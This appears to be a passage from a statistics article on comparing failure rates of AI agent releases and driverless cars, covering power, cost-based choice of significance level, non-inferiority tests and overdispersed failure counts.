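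AI developers face the same problem when a safety test finds nothing. Kaur considers a model that produces no harmful output on 520 prompts designed to elicit it, the number in a widely used red-team benchmark called AdvBench. She asks how well this result distinguishes a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would have a 59% chance of a clean result, and a model with the lower rate would have a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is the first divided by the second, or 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence either way. An evaluator who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. Exactly one harmful output would have been somewhat stronger evidence for the higher rate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

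The same result, zero harmful outputs in 520 prompts, is much more useful for common harms. The likelihood ratio for a harm rate of 1% against 0.5% is about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The result also puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate. Rare harms require very large benchmarks. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would still produce no harmful outputs in a test of 10,000 prompts 37% of the time. All these figures assume that the prompts are independent.

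Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. At those rates, the models would produce an average of 37 and 18 harmful outputs. The total of 55 is almost the same as the 54 failures needed to detect a rate ratio of 2 with equal exposure, although Kaur measures exposure in prompts rather than agent-hours.

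### Mileage estimates for driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made similar calculations for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. For an 80% chance of showing that driverless cars had a death rate 20% below the human one, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars.

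Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven farther than the first of these distances. They had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and more than 300 million by late October, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June, its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

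Driving 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about 3.3 deaths in 300 million miles. Equally dangerous driverless cars would still have one death or none 16% of the time, so a single death over that distance would leave the comparison inconclusive. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test fatal crashes separately. Its competitors have much less data. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that it was unclear whether these included supervised driving. Human drivers would have about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so equally dangerous cars would have no deaths 90% of the time.

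At its June pace, Waymo would take about 50 more years to reach the estimated 11 billion miles. But that estimate depends heavily on the assumption that driverless cars are only 20% safer. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. An exact Poisson calculation shows that if deaths fell by 80%, about 580 million miles would give at least 80% power, and Waymo could cover the remaining distance in less than two years. This assumes that the 2016 national death rate is the right comparison for the city streets where Waymo mostly drives, and that deaths fall by about as much as injuries.

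## Choosing the false-positive level

With 15 failures in total, the exact test at the 5% level rejects equal rates if at least 9 of them are B's. If B's true failure rate is three times A's, this rule misses the difference 39% of the time. The company could reduce that figure by collecting more data or by accepting more false alarms. Lowering the cutoff to 7 failures would reduce it to 9.5%, but would also flag 20% of the releases that are no worse than A.

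### The trade-off curve

The trade-off curve β(α) gives the false-negative rate at each false-positive level for a given rate ratio and amount of data. The table shows part of this curve for 15 failures when B has half of A's exposure. Each failure has a one-in-three chance of being B's if the rates are equal, a 50% chance if R = 2 and a 60% chance if R = 3, so every entry is a binomial probability.

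| Failures of B needed to reject | α | β if R = 3 | β if R = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0085 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.031 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.088 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.095 | 0.30 |

β always falls as α rises. If the cutoff is lowered from 9 to 8, the test still rejects at every count of 9 or more and now also rejects at 8. A count of 8 can occur whether or not the rates are equal, so α rises and β falls. Pandey and colleagues prove the same for continuous test statistics by showing that the slope of β(α) is negative.

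If there is no true difference, the chance of not rejecting is 1 − α. Pandey and colleagues point out that a coin with probability α of heads would do equally well. If the company rejects on heads, it will flag a fraction α of all releases, good or bad. A test is useful only to the extent that its curve lies below the line at 1 − α.

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, use the same curve to measure how hard it is for an attacker to tell whether a dataset includes a particular person. They define the curve as the lowest β any test can achieve at each α, and note that it must be convex, so it flattens as α grows. In the company's case, moving the cutoff from 10 to 9 lowers β 9.3 times as much as it raises α. The next three steps lower β 3.1, 1.03 and 0.34 times as much as they raise α.

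These figures are likelihood ratios. B is 9.3 times as likely to have exactly 9 failures if R = 3 as it is if the rates are equal, and each failure below 9 divides this ratio by three. Collecting more data lowers the whole curve.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

To choose a point on the curve, the company needs to know how much each kind of error costs and how often new releases are bad. Suppose that a fraction π of releases have R = 3 and the rest have R = 1. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the expected loss per release is

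(1 − π) × F × α + π × M × β

*Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors* (Grieve, 2024) reviews several versions of this formula for clinical trials and traces the idea to the statisticians Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley.

Suppose that if the company misses the problem, B will run for another 100,000 hours before anyone notices. At three times A's estimated rate, B would have 60 extra failures in that time. If each failure costs $1,000 and withdrawing a good release costs $6,000, a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. Suppose also that a fifth of the comparisons that end with 15 failures involve a release with R = 3. The losses below are multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

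| Failures of B needed to reject | Loss if the costs are equal | Loss if a miss costs 10 times as much | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.126 | 1.200 | 92% |
| 9 | **0.103** | 0.805 | 83% |
| 8 | 0.113 | 0.497 | 69% |
| 7 | 0.181 | **0.353** | 53% |
| 6 | 0.312 | 0.373 | 39% |

If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, the best cutoff is 9 failures, which is also the cutoff for the conventional 5% level. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the best cutoff is 7, which gives a false-positive level of 20%. Using the 5% level in that case would more than double the expected loss.

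We can find the best cutoff without calculating the whole table. Rejecting at a given count lowers the expected loss if the likelihood ratio of that count is above

(1 − π)F / (πM)

If a false positive and a miss are equally bad, this threshold is 4, so the company should reject at 9 failures (a likelihood ratio of 9.3) but not at 8 (3.1). If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold is 0.4, so the company should reject at 7 failures (1.03) but not at 6 (0.34).

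The cost estimates can be rough, because a cutoff of 7 is best whenever a miss costs between 3.9 and 11.7 times as much as a false alarm. A cutoff of 9 is best only if the multiple is between 0.43 and 1.3, so a company that uses the 5% level here is acting as though the two errors cost about the same. That seems wrong for many monitoring decisions. Spotify's *Statistical Methods* distinguishes metrics that a change is meant to improve, for which the company strictly controls false positives, from "guardrail" metrics that should not get worse. For guardrails, Spotify is more concerned about missing a real deterioration, because releasing something harmful usually costs more than a false alarm.

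The best α also depends on the amount of data. With the tenfold cost ratio, the likelihood-ratio threshold stays at 0.4, but the corresponding α falls from 20% at 15 failures to 9% at 30 and 2.2% at 60. With more data, the company can reduce both misses and false alarms, and it makes sense to do some of each.

Keeping α at 5% can mislead in large samples. *Justify Your Alpha* warns that when power is very high, a p-value below the chosen level can be more likely under the null hypothesis than under the alternative, a problem known as Lindley's paradox. If B had 27 of the 60 failures, the p-value would be 4.0% and the company would reject equal rates. But that count is 2.7 times as probable if the rates are equal as it is if B's rate is three times A's. The result is therefore poor evidence of a tripling, though a smaller difference might explain it better than either hypothesis, since B's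 observed rate is only 1.6 times A's.

### How many alarms are real

The last column of the table of losses is the number of correct alarms divided by all alarms:

π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

At the cutoff of 7, almost half of the alarms are false. That cutoff can still be the right choice, since a false alarm does little harm compared with a miss.

The 83% figure is an average over all alarms, and the chance that B is a bad release is lower for borderline results. It is 70% when B has exactly 9 of the 15 failures. When B has exactly 7, it is about 20%, almost the same as before the trial. Under the tenfold loss ratio, withdrawing B is still the better choice, and it would be even with no data, because a 20% chance of a loss of 10 is worse than an 80% chance of a loss of 1. With this ratio, the trial is useful mainly because a low failure count can justify keeping B.

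The share of alarms that are real falls quickly as bad releases become rarer. If only one release in 50 had R = 3, 29% of alarms would be real at a cutoff of 9, and 8% at a cutoff of 7. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which discusses software experiments, warns that a high false-positive rate undermines users' trust in the testing platform. If engineers start to ignore alarms, the company will miss bad releases even when the test detects them, so it should allow for this when estimating the harm from a false alarm.

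*Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack and Bartoš, 2023) used p-values published in leading medical journals to estimate that 13% of clinical trial results significant at the 5% level are false positives. A 1% level would lower this share to less than 5%. A software company can't use these figures, because they depend on how often the treatments in those trials work and on the trials' power. It would have to estimate its own share from its release history.

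### The case for a conventional level

The main argument for a conventional level is that companies rarely know the costs or the share of bad releases. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (Aisbett, 2024) gives this as the probable reason few researchers choose α by cost. It also cites an objection by Mayo and Morey that there is no unique set of past cases from which to estimate how often a hypothesis is true. For release B, the company could use all its past releases, only the major ones, or only those of coding agents, and each choice might give a different π.

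A false-positive level optimized for a wrong estimate of the share of bad releases can be worse than the conventional level. Suppose the company believes that one in five releases is bad and chooses a cutoff of 7, but the true share is one in 50. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 10, the expected loss per release is 0.218, compared with 0.108 at the conventional cutoff of 9.

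A fixed level also limits manipulation. If a team can choose its α after seeing a p-value of 3.1%, it can pick 1% to keep the release or 5% to withdraw it, and find a plausible cost estimate to support either choice. Outsiders who can't check the team's estimates have good reason to prefer a level the team did not choose. Some researchers want a stricter convention for this purpose. Grieve describes a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues to require a level of 0.5% for claims of new findings, and a reply by Lakens and colleagues that researchers should instead justify a level for each study.

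Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) argue in *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests* that a fixed α does not treat all studies alike, because it fixes the false-positive rate but lets the rate of missed differences vary with the sample size. In the company's case, a test at the 5% level misses a threefold increase in the failure rate 39% of the time with 15 failures, but less than 1% of the time with 60.

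Mudge and colleagues give the example of a study that compared tadpole numbers in 8 lakes that had never had fish and 3 lakes from which researchers had removed trout. The difference had a p-value of 0.14, and the original study reported it as non-significant. But at the 5% level, the test had a 49% chance of missing even a large difference (1.5 standard deviations). Mudge and colleagues minimised the average of the two error rates and got an α of 19% and a β of 21%, which made the difference significant. They still thought there were too few lakes for a strong conclusion.

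This reanalysis assumes that a real difference and no difference were equally likely beforehand. Mudge and colleagues call this the only rational assumption when reliable information is lacking, which seems too strong. A Poisson example in *On the Nuisance Parameter Elimination Principle in Hypothesis Testing* (Flórez Rivera, Esteves and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the assumption matters. A factory finds 2 defects in one audit sample and 9 in the next, which is the same size. The two-sided p-value is 0.065. The paper's method weighs equal rates against a spread of possible ratios. If the two kinds of error matter equally, it sets the level for a total of 11 defects at 0.227, so the factory should conclude that quality has changed.

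However, the 2 and 9 split is only 3.1 times as probable under their alternative as under equal rates. If the factory's process had shown no change in four periods out of five, the probability of no change after seeing the defects would be 56%. If both kinds of error cost the same, the factory would then reach the opposite conclusion, that the process had not changed.

The convention also does little harm when it is close to the best level. In Grieve's main example, a trial of a drug for restless legs has 64 patients in each group, and a false positive is treated as three times as bad as a miss. The best one-sided α is 3.6%, with a β of 15%. The usual 2.5% gives a β of 19%, which raises the weighted average of the two error rates only from 6.5% to 6.7%.

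Neyman remarked in 1957 that the level should depend on the circumstances of each problem (quoted in Lakens, 2019). A company has a strong case for following this advice when making an internal decision about a release, because it bears most of the costs and can estimate them at least roughly. A conventional level is probably better for a public claim that a competitor's system fails more often. The best α depends on the total number of events, which the company does not yet know, so fixing a cost-based rule in advance means writing down π, the costs and the ratio it wants to detect.

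As a compromise, Aisbett suggests testing at several levels and taking stronger action when the result passes a stricter one. The company might stop giving B new customers at 7 or 8 failures out of 15, and withdraw it at 9 or more. Aisbett's calculations suggest that this approach won't minimise the expected loss, but may on average do better than a single "optimal" level based on wrong estimates.

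### Showing that a new release is not much worse

A large p-value does not show that two releases are equally reliable, but researchers often treat it as if it did. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

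Suppose B had failed 3 times in its 10,000 hours, matching A's observed rate. The one-sided p-value for equal rates would be 62%. But if B's true rate were twice A's, B would have 3 or fewer of the two systems' 9 combined failures 25% of the time, so the data would be compatible with both equal rates and a doubling.

To show that a release is acceptable, the company needs a non-inferiority test, which reverses the roles of the hypotheses. The company first chooses a margin R0 above 1, the smallest ratio of new to old failure rates that it would find unacceptable. The null hypothesis is that the new system's rate is at least R0 times the old one's. The company rejects this if the new system has few enough failures. It calculates the p-value using the conditional test with a ratio of R0, but takes the probability of n1 or fewer failures instead of n1 or more.

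Suppose that another pair of releases had equal exposure, with 30 failures for the old one and 27 for the new one, and that the margin is 1.5. At that ratio, the new release's expected share of the failures is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If the new release were 1.5 times as failure-prone, it would average 34.2 of the 57 failures, and its chance of having 27 or fewer would be

Σ C(57, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(57−j), for j from 0 to 27

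This sum is 0.036, so at the 5% level the company can conclude that the new release's failure rate is less than 1.5 times the old one's. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the ratio is about 1.44. With 10 and 9 failures, the observed ratio would be the same, but the p-value would be 0.19 and the company could not conclude this.

A non-inferiority test also swaps the roles of α and β. α now limits the chance of accepting a release that is at least 1.5 times as failure-prone, and β is the chance of failing to clear a good one. This suits a company that fears misses more than false alarms, because it can cap the chance of a miss at a chosen level however little data it has. Having too little data makes it hard to clear good releases.

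With 57 failures and a margin of 1.5, a new release as reliable as the old one has only a 40% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 150 failures, according to the usual sample-size formula. *A statistical simulation model for field testing of non-target organisms* describes the same difficulty in simulated field trials of genetically modified plants. To pass, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of two Poisson means had to lie entirely between ½ and 2. With few replications, the interval often crossed one of these limits even though the true means were equal.

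The choice of margin can decide the result. In the example, a margin of 1.4 would have given a p-value above 5%, so the company has to set the margin before it sees the counts. It should also consider how large an increase the margin allows. *Online-Mediated HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis Care and Reduced Monitoring Frequency*, the protocol for a trial of online care for men who take medicine to prevent HIV infection, uses a margin of 1.8 for the rate of unprotected sex acts. If the rate under standard care is 36 per 100 person-years, as expected, a true rate of 60 under the new care would count as non-inferior.

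### Does the null distribution matter?

The p-values so far come from the binomial distribution, which is correct if the counts are Poisson. Real failure counts often aren't Poisson, but Pandey and colleagues claim that a more realistic null distribution cannot improve the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Their theorem states that in any one-sided test, replacing the null distribution with any other that covers the same possible values leaves β(α) unchanged, where β is the miss rate and α is the actual false-positive rate.

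Suppose the total number of failures is fixed at 15, and let Z be a random count that takes each value from 0 to 15 with positive probability. The new p-value for j failures of B is the probability that Z is at least j. This gets smaller as j increases, so rejecting when the p-value is at or below some level means rejecting when j reaches some cutoff. The binomial test also rejects at a cutoff, so the two tests have the same possible cutoffs. Each cutoff has the same actual α and β in either test, because these depend on how B's failures arise and not on Z.

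For example, suppose Z gives each of the 16 possible counts a probability of 1/16. The p-value for 9 failures becomes 7/16, or 0.44, which is meaningless as a probability. But if the company sets its level at 0.44, it will reject at 9 or more failures, with the same α of 3.1% and β of 39% as before. Changing the null distribution changes only the nominal level that corresponds to each cutoff. Pandey and colleagues conclude that looking for a better null distribution would not improve the trade-off.

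This conclusion is too strong for the test they use, because the total number of failures varies. The company sets one nominal level for every possible total, and its overall error rates are averages over those totals. The p-values then rank results across totals as well as within each one, so they determine whether the test rejects, say, 2 failures out of 2 before 3 out of 4. A new null distribution can change the order of results with different totals, though not of those with the same total. The proof by Pandey and colleagues does not cover this reordering because it uses a single null distribution.

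The theorem fails in the following small example. Two releases, A and B, run side by side with equal exposure, and a coin toss decides whether the trial stops at the second failure or the fourth. Under the correct null distribution, each failure has a ½ chance of being B's. Suppose an analyst instead uses a binomial distribution in which that chance is ¼. The true ratio of B's failure rate to A's is either 1 or 3, and if it is 3, each failure has a ¾ chance of being B's. The probabilities in the last two columns account for the coin toss.

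| Failures of B | p-value with ½ | p-value with ¼ | Probability if R = 1 | Probability if R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.063 | 0.004 | 3.1% | 15.8% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 12.5% | 28.1% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.313 | 0.051 | 12.5% | 21.1% |

With the correct distribution and a nominal level of 0.25, the test rejects at 4 of 4 and 2 of 2. With the replacement distribution and a nominal level of 0.051, it rejects at 4 of 4 and 3 of 4. The actual false-positive rate is 15.6% in both cases, but the false-negative rate is 56% with the correct distribution and 63% with the replacement. The replacement therefore changes β(α), the false-negative rate at a given false-positive rate.

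The first version does better because 2 of 2 is stronger evidence than 3 of 4, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 rather than 1.69. *Unified Enhancement of Privacy Bounds for Mixture Mechanisms via f-Differential Privacy* (2023) shows that, for mixtures of this kind, a tester gets the best average trade-off by applying the same likelihood-ratio threshold in every part of the mixture, which here means at every total. The cost-based rule does this, which is why its α fell from 20% to 2.2% as the total rose from 15 to 60. A test that uses the same nominal level at every total does not keep the threshold constant, so it may not give the best average trade-off even with the correct null distribution.

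With ordinary Poisson counts, using the wrong expected share for B can lower β at a given α. It makes the test more likely to reject when the total is high, and a worse release tends to raise the total. But the false-positive rate then depends on the base failure rate, which the company doesn't know. The conditional test was designed to avoid that dependence. A replacement that keeps B's expected share correct and only widens the spread should matter much less, because at large totals it ranks the results in nearly the same order.

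## When failures cluster or workloads differ

The conditional binomial test gave a p-value of 3.1% for releases A and B because it treated their 15 failures as 15 independent events. Suppose instead that every outage stops three copies of the agent at once and leaves three failure records. B then had three outages and A had two. If the releases are equally reliable, each outage had a one-in-three chance of being B's, and the chance that B would have at least three of the five is

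(10 × 4 + 5 × 2 + 1) / 243 = 51/243 = 0.21

The observed ratio is still 3, but the evidence that B is worse has almost disappeared.

Cloud services often have failures of this kind. When a physical machine at Azure crashes, every virtual machine on it goes down too. Pandey and colleagues consider a physical machine that runs 10 virtual machines for 10 days, at a time when Azure had about 10 interruptions per 100 machine-years. The expected number of interruptions is 0.027. If the interruptions were independent, the chance of 10 or more would be about 6 × 10^(−23). But if every interruption came from a crash of the whole machine, the chance of 10 would be 0.27%, and a large fleet would regularly have such crashes. Azure ranks small groups of machines by their p-values to decide which to investigate first. A crashed machine may well belong at the top of that list, but its p-value is not a meaningful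 probability.

A single bug in an AI service can cause many failures. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug degraded answers to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests for a month. A separate bug affected both Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), there were three bugs in all. A test that counted each bad answer as an independent failure would have greatly overstated the evidence. The bug that affected both models also violates the test's assumption that the two systems' counts are independent.

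### How clustering raises the false-positive rate

Counts are overdispersed when their variance exceeds their mean. Write φ for the variance divided by the mean, which is 1 under the Poisson model. If φ is the same for both releases, the standard deviation of the test's z score is √φ instead of 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when z is above 1.645, so with equal failure rates it rejects with probability

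P(Z > 1.645/√φ)

where Z is a standard normal variable. To bring the actual false-positive rate back to 5%, the company has to raise the cutoff to 1.645√φ, which means choosing a lower nominal level.

| Variance divided by mean (φ) | Actual false-positive rate at a nominal 5% | Nominal level that gives an actual 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 9% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.2% |
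| 5 | 23% | 0.01% |

These are large-sample figures, but small samples give similar results. If outages always leave three records and the two releases average five outages in total, the exact test at the 5% level wrongly rejects 16% of the time. With 15 independent failures on average, it would do so 3.1% of the time.

Choosing a different Poisson-based test doesn't solve the problem. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, simulated pairs of counts with equal underlying rates. One count had a mean of 10, and the other had five times the exposure and a mean of 50. They applied the likelihood-ratio test and three Bayesian tests to 100,000 pairs at each level of overdispersion. The false-positive rates of all four tests began to rise when the variance was about 10% above the mean, and kept rising up to the highest variance they tried, 11 times the mean.

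### Several records from one cause

In a compound Poisson process, causes occur as a Poisson process and each cause produces a random number of records, C. Let λ be the rate of causes, so that exposure t has λt causes on average. Given N causes, the number of records has mean N × E[C] and variance N × Var(C), where E[C] is the average number of records per cause. Since N also varies, the total variance has a second part, λt(E[C])². Adding the two parts gives

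mean = λt E[C]

variance = λt (Var(C) + (E[C])²) = λt E[C²]

so φ = E[C²]/E[C]. The general variance formula printed by Pandey and colleagues has the square of the average, (E[C])², where it needs the average of the square, E[C²]. The two are equal only if every cause produces the same number of records.

The difference matters when a few causes produce most of the records. In the next table, each cause produces three records on average. The last column gives the number of independent failures needed to estimate a rate as precisely as with 100 causes, which is 100 × (E[C])²/E[C²].

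| Records per cause | φ | Independent failures equivalent to 100 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 100 |
| 1 or 5, equally often | 4.3 | 69 |
| 1 in nine cases out of ten, otherwise 21 | 15 | 20 |

In the last row, 100 causes produce about 300 records, but those records provide only as much information as 20 independent failures would. Software bugs may often follow this pattern, since a bug can affect anything from a single task to every customer.

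### A failure rate that itself varies

Counts can also be overdispersed when each record has its own cause. In a mixed Poisson process, nature draws a failure rate L at random for each observation window, and failures then follow a Poisson process at that rate until the window ends. The rate might depend, for example, on how engineers configured the servers for a particular deployment. Averaged over possible values of L, the count N in a window of length t has

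E(N) = t E(L)

V(N) = t E(L) + t² V(L)

If L has a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, then N has a negative binomial distribution. The variance of N is μ + kμ², where μ is the mean count and k is V(L)/(E(L))², the square of the rate's relative standard deviation.

Dividing the count by t gives the estimated rate, whose variance is

E(L)/t + V(L)

More exposure shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. A single window contains only one draw of L, however long it lasts, so the company can learn that draw precisely but learns little about the average. Using w independent windows of equal length divides the whole variance by w, so it approaches zero as windows are added.

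For a comparison of two releases with w0 and w1 windows, the same reasoning gives an approximate variance for the logarithm of the observed ratio:

1/n0 + 1/n1 + k(1/w0 + 1/w1)

The first two terms are the ones in the Wald test. The last term depends only on the number of windows and how much the rate varies between them.

Pandey and colleagues calculated the effect numerically for two negative binomial processes with different average rates, using a nominal level of 5%. With one window for each system, the false-negative rate β levelled off at about 34% as the window grew longer. When they added windows instead, β fell to zero. They state the general result as a conjecture.

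The 34% figure understates the problem with a single long window. As the window grows, the Poisson test becomes sensitive enough to flag B whenever B happened to draw a higher rate than A. If the two releases have the same distribution of rates, that happens half the time, so the false-positive rate approaches 50% while the nominal level stays at 5%.

Correcting for this makes the test miss more real differences. Suppose the failure rate follows a gamma distribution with a standard deviation half its mean (k = 0.25), and B's average rate is three times A's. With one endless deployment of each release, the Poisson test misses the difference 7% of the time, but it also flags half of all equally good releases. To lower the false-positive rate to 5%, the company would have to flag B only when the observed ratio is above 3.4, and it would then miss the difference 57% of the time. With five long,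 independent deployments of each release, it would miss the difference about 4% of the time.

Cutting one deployment's log into daily windows does not help if every day shares the same configuration. The company needs new samples of whatever makes the rate vary, such as other deployments or customers.

A failure rate that varies on a fixed schedule is less of a problem. If failures are more common during office hours but otherwise independent, the total count is still Poisson, with a mean equal to the rate added up over the period. This variation affects the comparison only if A and B ran at different hours.

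### Does breaking the Poisson model hurt the test?

Pandey and colleagues argue that violating a test's assumptions need not make it worse, and report three results in support.

When every cause produces exactly l records, the trade-off curve (β at each actual false-positive rate) is provably the same as for ordinary Poisson failures. Each system's count is l times its number of causes, so the causes split between the two systems with the same probabilities as ordinary Poisson failures. The proof resets the cutoff for each total, which is equivalent to dividing the counts by l and testing the numbers of causes.

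They also simulated causes that each produce a binomial number of records, with l possible records each occurring with probability 0.7. The trade-off was worse than for Poisson failures but improved as l increased, even though the counts became less like Poisson counts. In the abstract, they describe this as a case where violating the assumptions improves the test's performance.

The formulas for compound counts explain the improvement. Each cause gives as much information as 0.7l/(0.7l + 0.3) independent failures, which is 0.70 when l = 1, 0.92 when l = 5 and 0.98 when l = 20. When l = 1, the data are Poisson failures with 30% missing. As l increases, fewer causes go unrecorded and the number of records per cause varies less relative to its mean. The trade-off therefore approaches the one for Poisson failures at the same rate of causes, but is never better. The simulation also holds the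 number of causes fixed, so a larger l means many more records. Binomial clusters are also a mild case. Clusters like those in the last row of the table would lose 80% of the information.

In the third experiment, the counts came from negative binomial processes. Pandey and colleagues compared the conditional binomial test with a Wald test designed for such data and found almost identical trade-off curves. They were unsure how to estimate the dispersion k, so they gave the Wald test the true value, which an analyst would not have. The simpler binomial test's performance is more impressive given that advantage.

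All three results compare β at the same actual false-positive rate, but the company chooses a nominal level, which can be far from the actual rate. The theorem about replacing the null distribution has the same limitation. An analyst who runs the test at a nominal 5% on counts with φ = 2 gets a low β partly because the test raises false alarms 12% of the time.

The remedy is to recalibrate the nominal level. In Pandey and colleagues' formula, the company first finds the cutoff that realistic data from equal systems would exceed 5% of the time. It then calculates the Poisson p-value at that cutoff and uses it as the nominal level. Azure built a simulator that does this for its engineers. The hard part is knowing what realistic data look like, which the company could learn from past trials in which two groups of machines ran the same release.

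Recalibration cannot recover the power lost to clustering. If B's failure rate is three times A's, the exact test has a 61% chance of detecting the difference from 15 independent failures, but only a 34% chance from five outages, even if those outages leave 15 records. The formula for detecting a doubling with equal exposures required 54 failures. With three records per outage, the company needs 54 outages, or 162 records. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat the waiting time calculated from the Poisson model as a lower bound when counts are overdispersed.

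Their claim is therefore correct for the trade-off curve in the cases they studied. That is a good reason to keep using a simple test, but not to trust its p-values when failures cluster.

### Checking for overdispersion

The company can divide each release's exposure into equal windows, count the failures in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. Suppose it splits A's 20,000 hours into ten windows of 2,000 hours and finds three failures in each of two windows and none in the other eight. The mean is 0.6, the variance is 1.6 and the ratio is 2.7. If six failures fell independently into ten windows, a ratio this high would occur 1.4% of the time, so this would be fairly strong evidence of clustering.

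A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence that failures are independent. With ten windows and Poisson counts, the ratio falls between about 0.3 and 2.1 in 95% of cases. A true φ of 2, enough to more than double the false-positive rate, could easily go unnoticed. Logs of earlier releases can help because they contain many more windows.

Comparing φ across window lengths can hint at the kind of overdispersion. If failures come in clusters that start and end within a window, φ stays about the same for daily and weekly windows. If the rate L varies from one period to another, φ equals 1 + tV(L)/E(L), so it rises with the window length t until the window is longer than the periods over which the rate holds steady.

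Formal tests for overdispersion can work well in larger datasets. In simulations reported in *The consequences of checking for zero-inflation and overdispersion* (2019), one test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the Poisson model in 3.7% to 5.1% of cases. The paper's advice is not to use a more complicated model as a precaution. When the data were Poisson, fitting models with an extra probability of a zero count raised the false-positive rate well above 5% as the sample grew.

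### Grouping records by cause

With only 15 failures, the company will usually learn more from reading the records than from any dispersion statistic. It needs a rule for deciding which records belong together, and reviewers should apply that rule blind, as they do when judging borderline failures.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for grouping incidents into failure modes. Two incidents belong to the same mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, and to different modes if preventing one would leave the other uncaught. The mechanism has to be concrete enough for two engineers to build equivalent versions from its description, so "be more careful" does not count. Reviewers should record the defect but not add a second failure for the missing test that would have caught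 it, which avoids counting one mistake twice.

A language model judge applied the rule to a set of 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. An earlier scoring had marked 1,033 sessions as possible failures, and the judge's descriptions of the failures it confirmed fell into 538 categories. The categories averaged fewer than two sessions each, so most failures in this dataset do not seem to have been repeats of a few common ones.

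Li and colleagues designed the rule to estimate how likely a new kind of failure is, and it can merge too many failures when the aim is to count independent events. Suppose all 15 of the company's failures involved an agent deleting files outside its project. One permission check would have prevented them all, so they are a single failure mode. But if they happened in unrelated tasks on different days, they are 15 independent events and the binomial test is valid. A permanent bug that makes each task fail independently with a small probability produces Poisson failures, and they make the release less reliable.

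Only records that share a triggering event, such as a server crash or one faulty instruction copied into many tasks, need merging. The company could use the same-mechanism rule to group candidates, then merge the records within each group that share a trigger.

How to count repeated failures from one bug also depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether B as shipped fails more often than A, every failure caused by a permanent bug in B counts. If it wants to know whether a new development process produces worse releases, B is a single sample from that process, and thousands of failures from B's one bug would provide little evidence about the next release.

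### Tests that allow for overdispersion

When grouping is impractical, the company can instead increase its estimate of chance variation. The quasi-Poisson method estimates φ from the data and multiplies the Poisson standard errors by √φ. The estimated rates stay the same and only the inference changes, according to the documentation of the R project topmodels. For A and B, the Wald test on the log ratio has z = 2.08. If φ is 2, z falls to 1.47 and the one-sided p-value rises from 0.019 to 0.07.

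Quasi-Poisson assumes that the variance is proportional to the mean, which fits failures that occur in clusters of a stable size. It fits less well when the rate varies between windows of very different lengths, because the variance then has a term that grows with the square of the window length. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) shows that quasi-Poisson then underestimates the variance and raises the false-positive rate.

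A negative binomial model includes the squared term. Suppose the company has ten 2,000-hour windows for A and five for B, and the failure rate varies between windows with a standard deviation equal to its mean (k = 1). The variance of the log ratio is then 1/6 + 1/9 + 1/10 + 1/5 = 0.58, so z = 1.099/0.76 = 1.45 and the p-value is 0.074.

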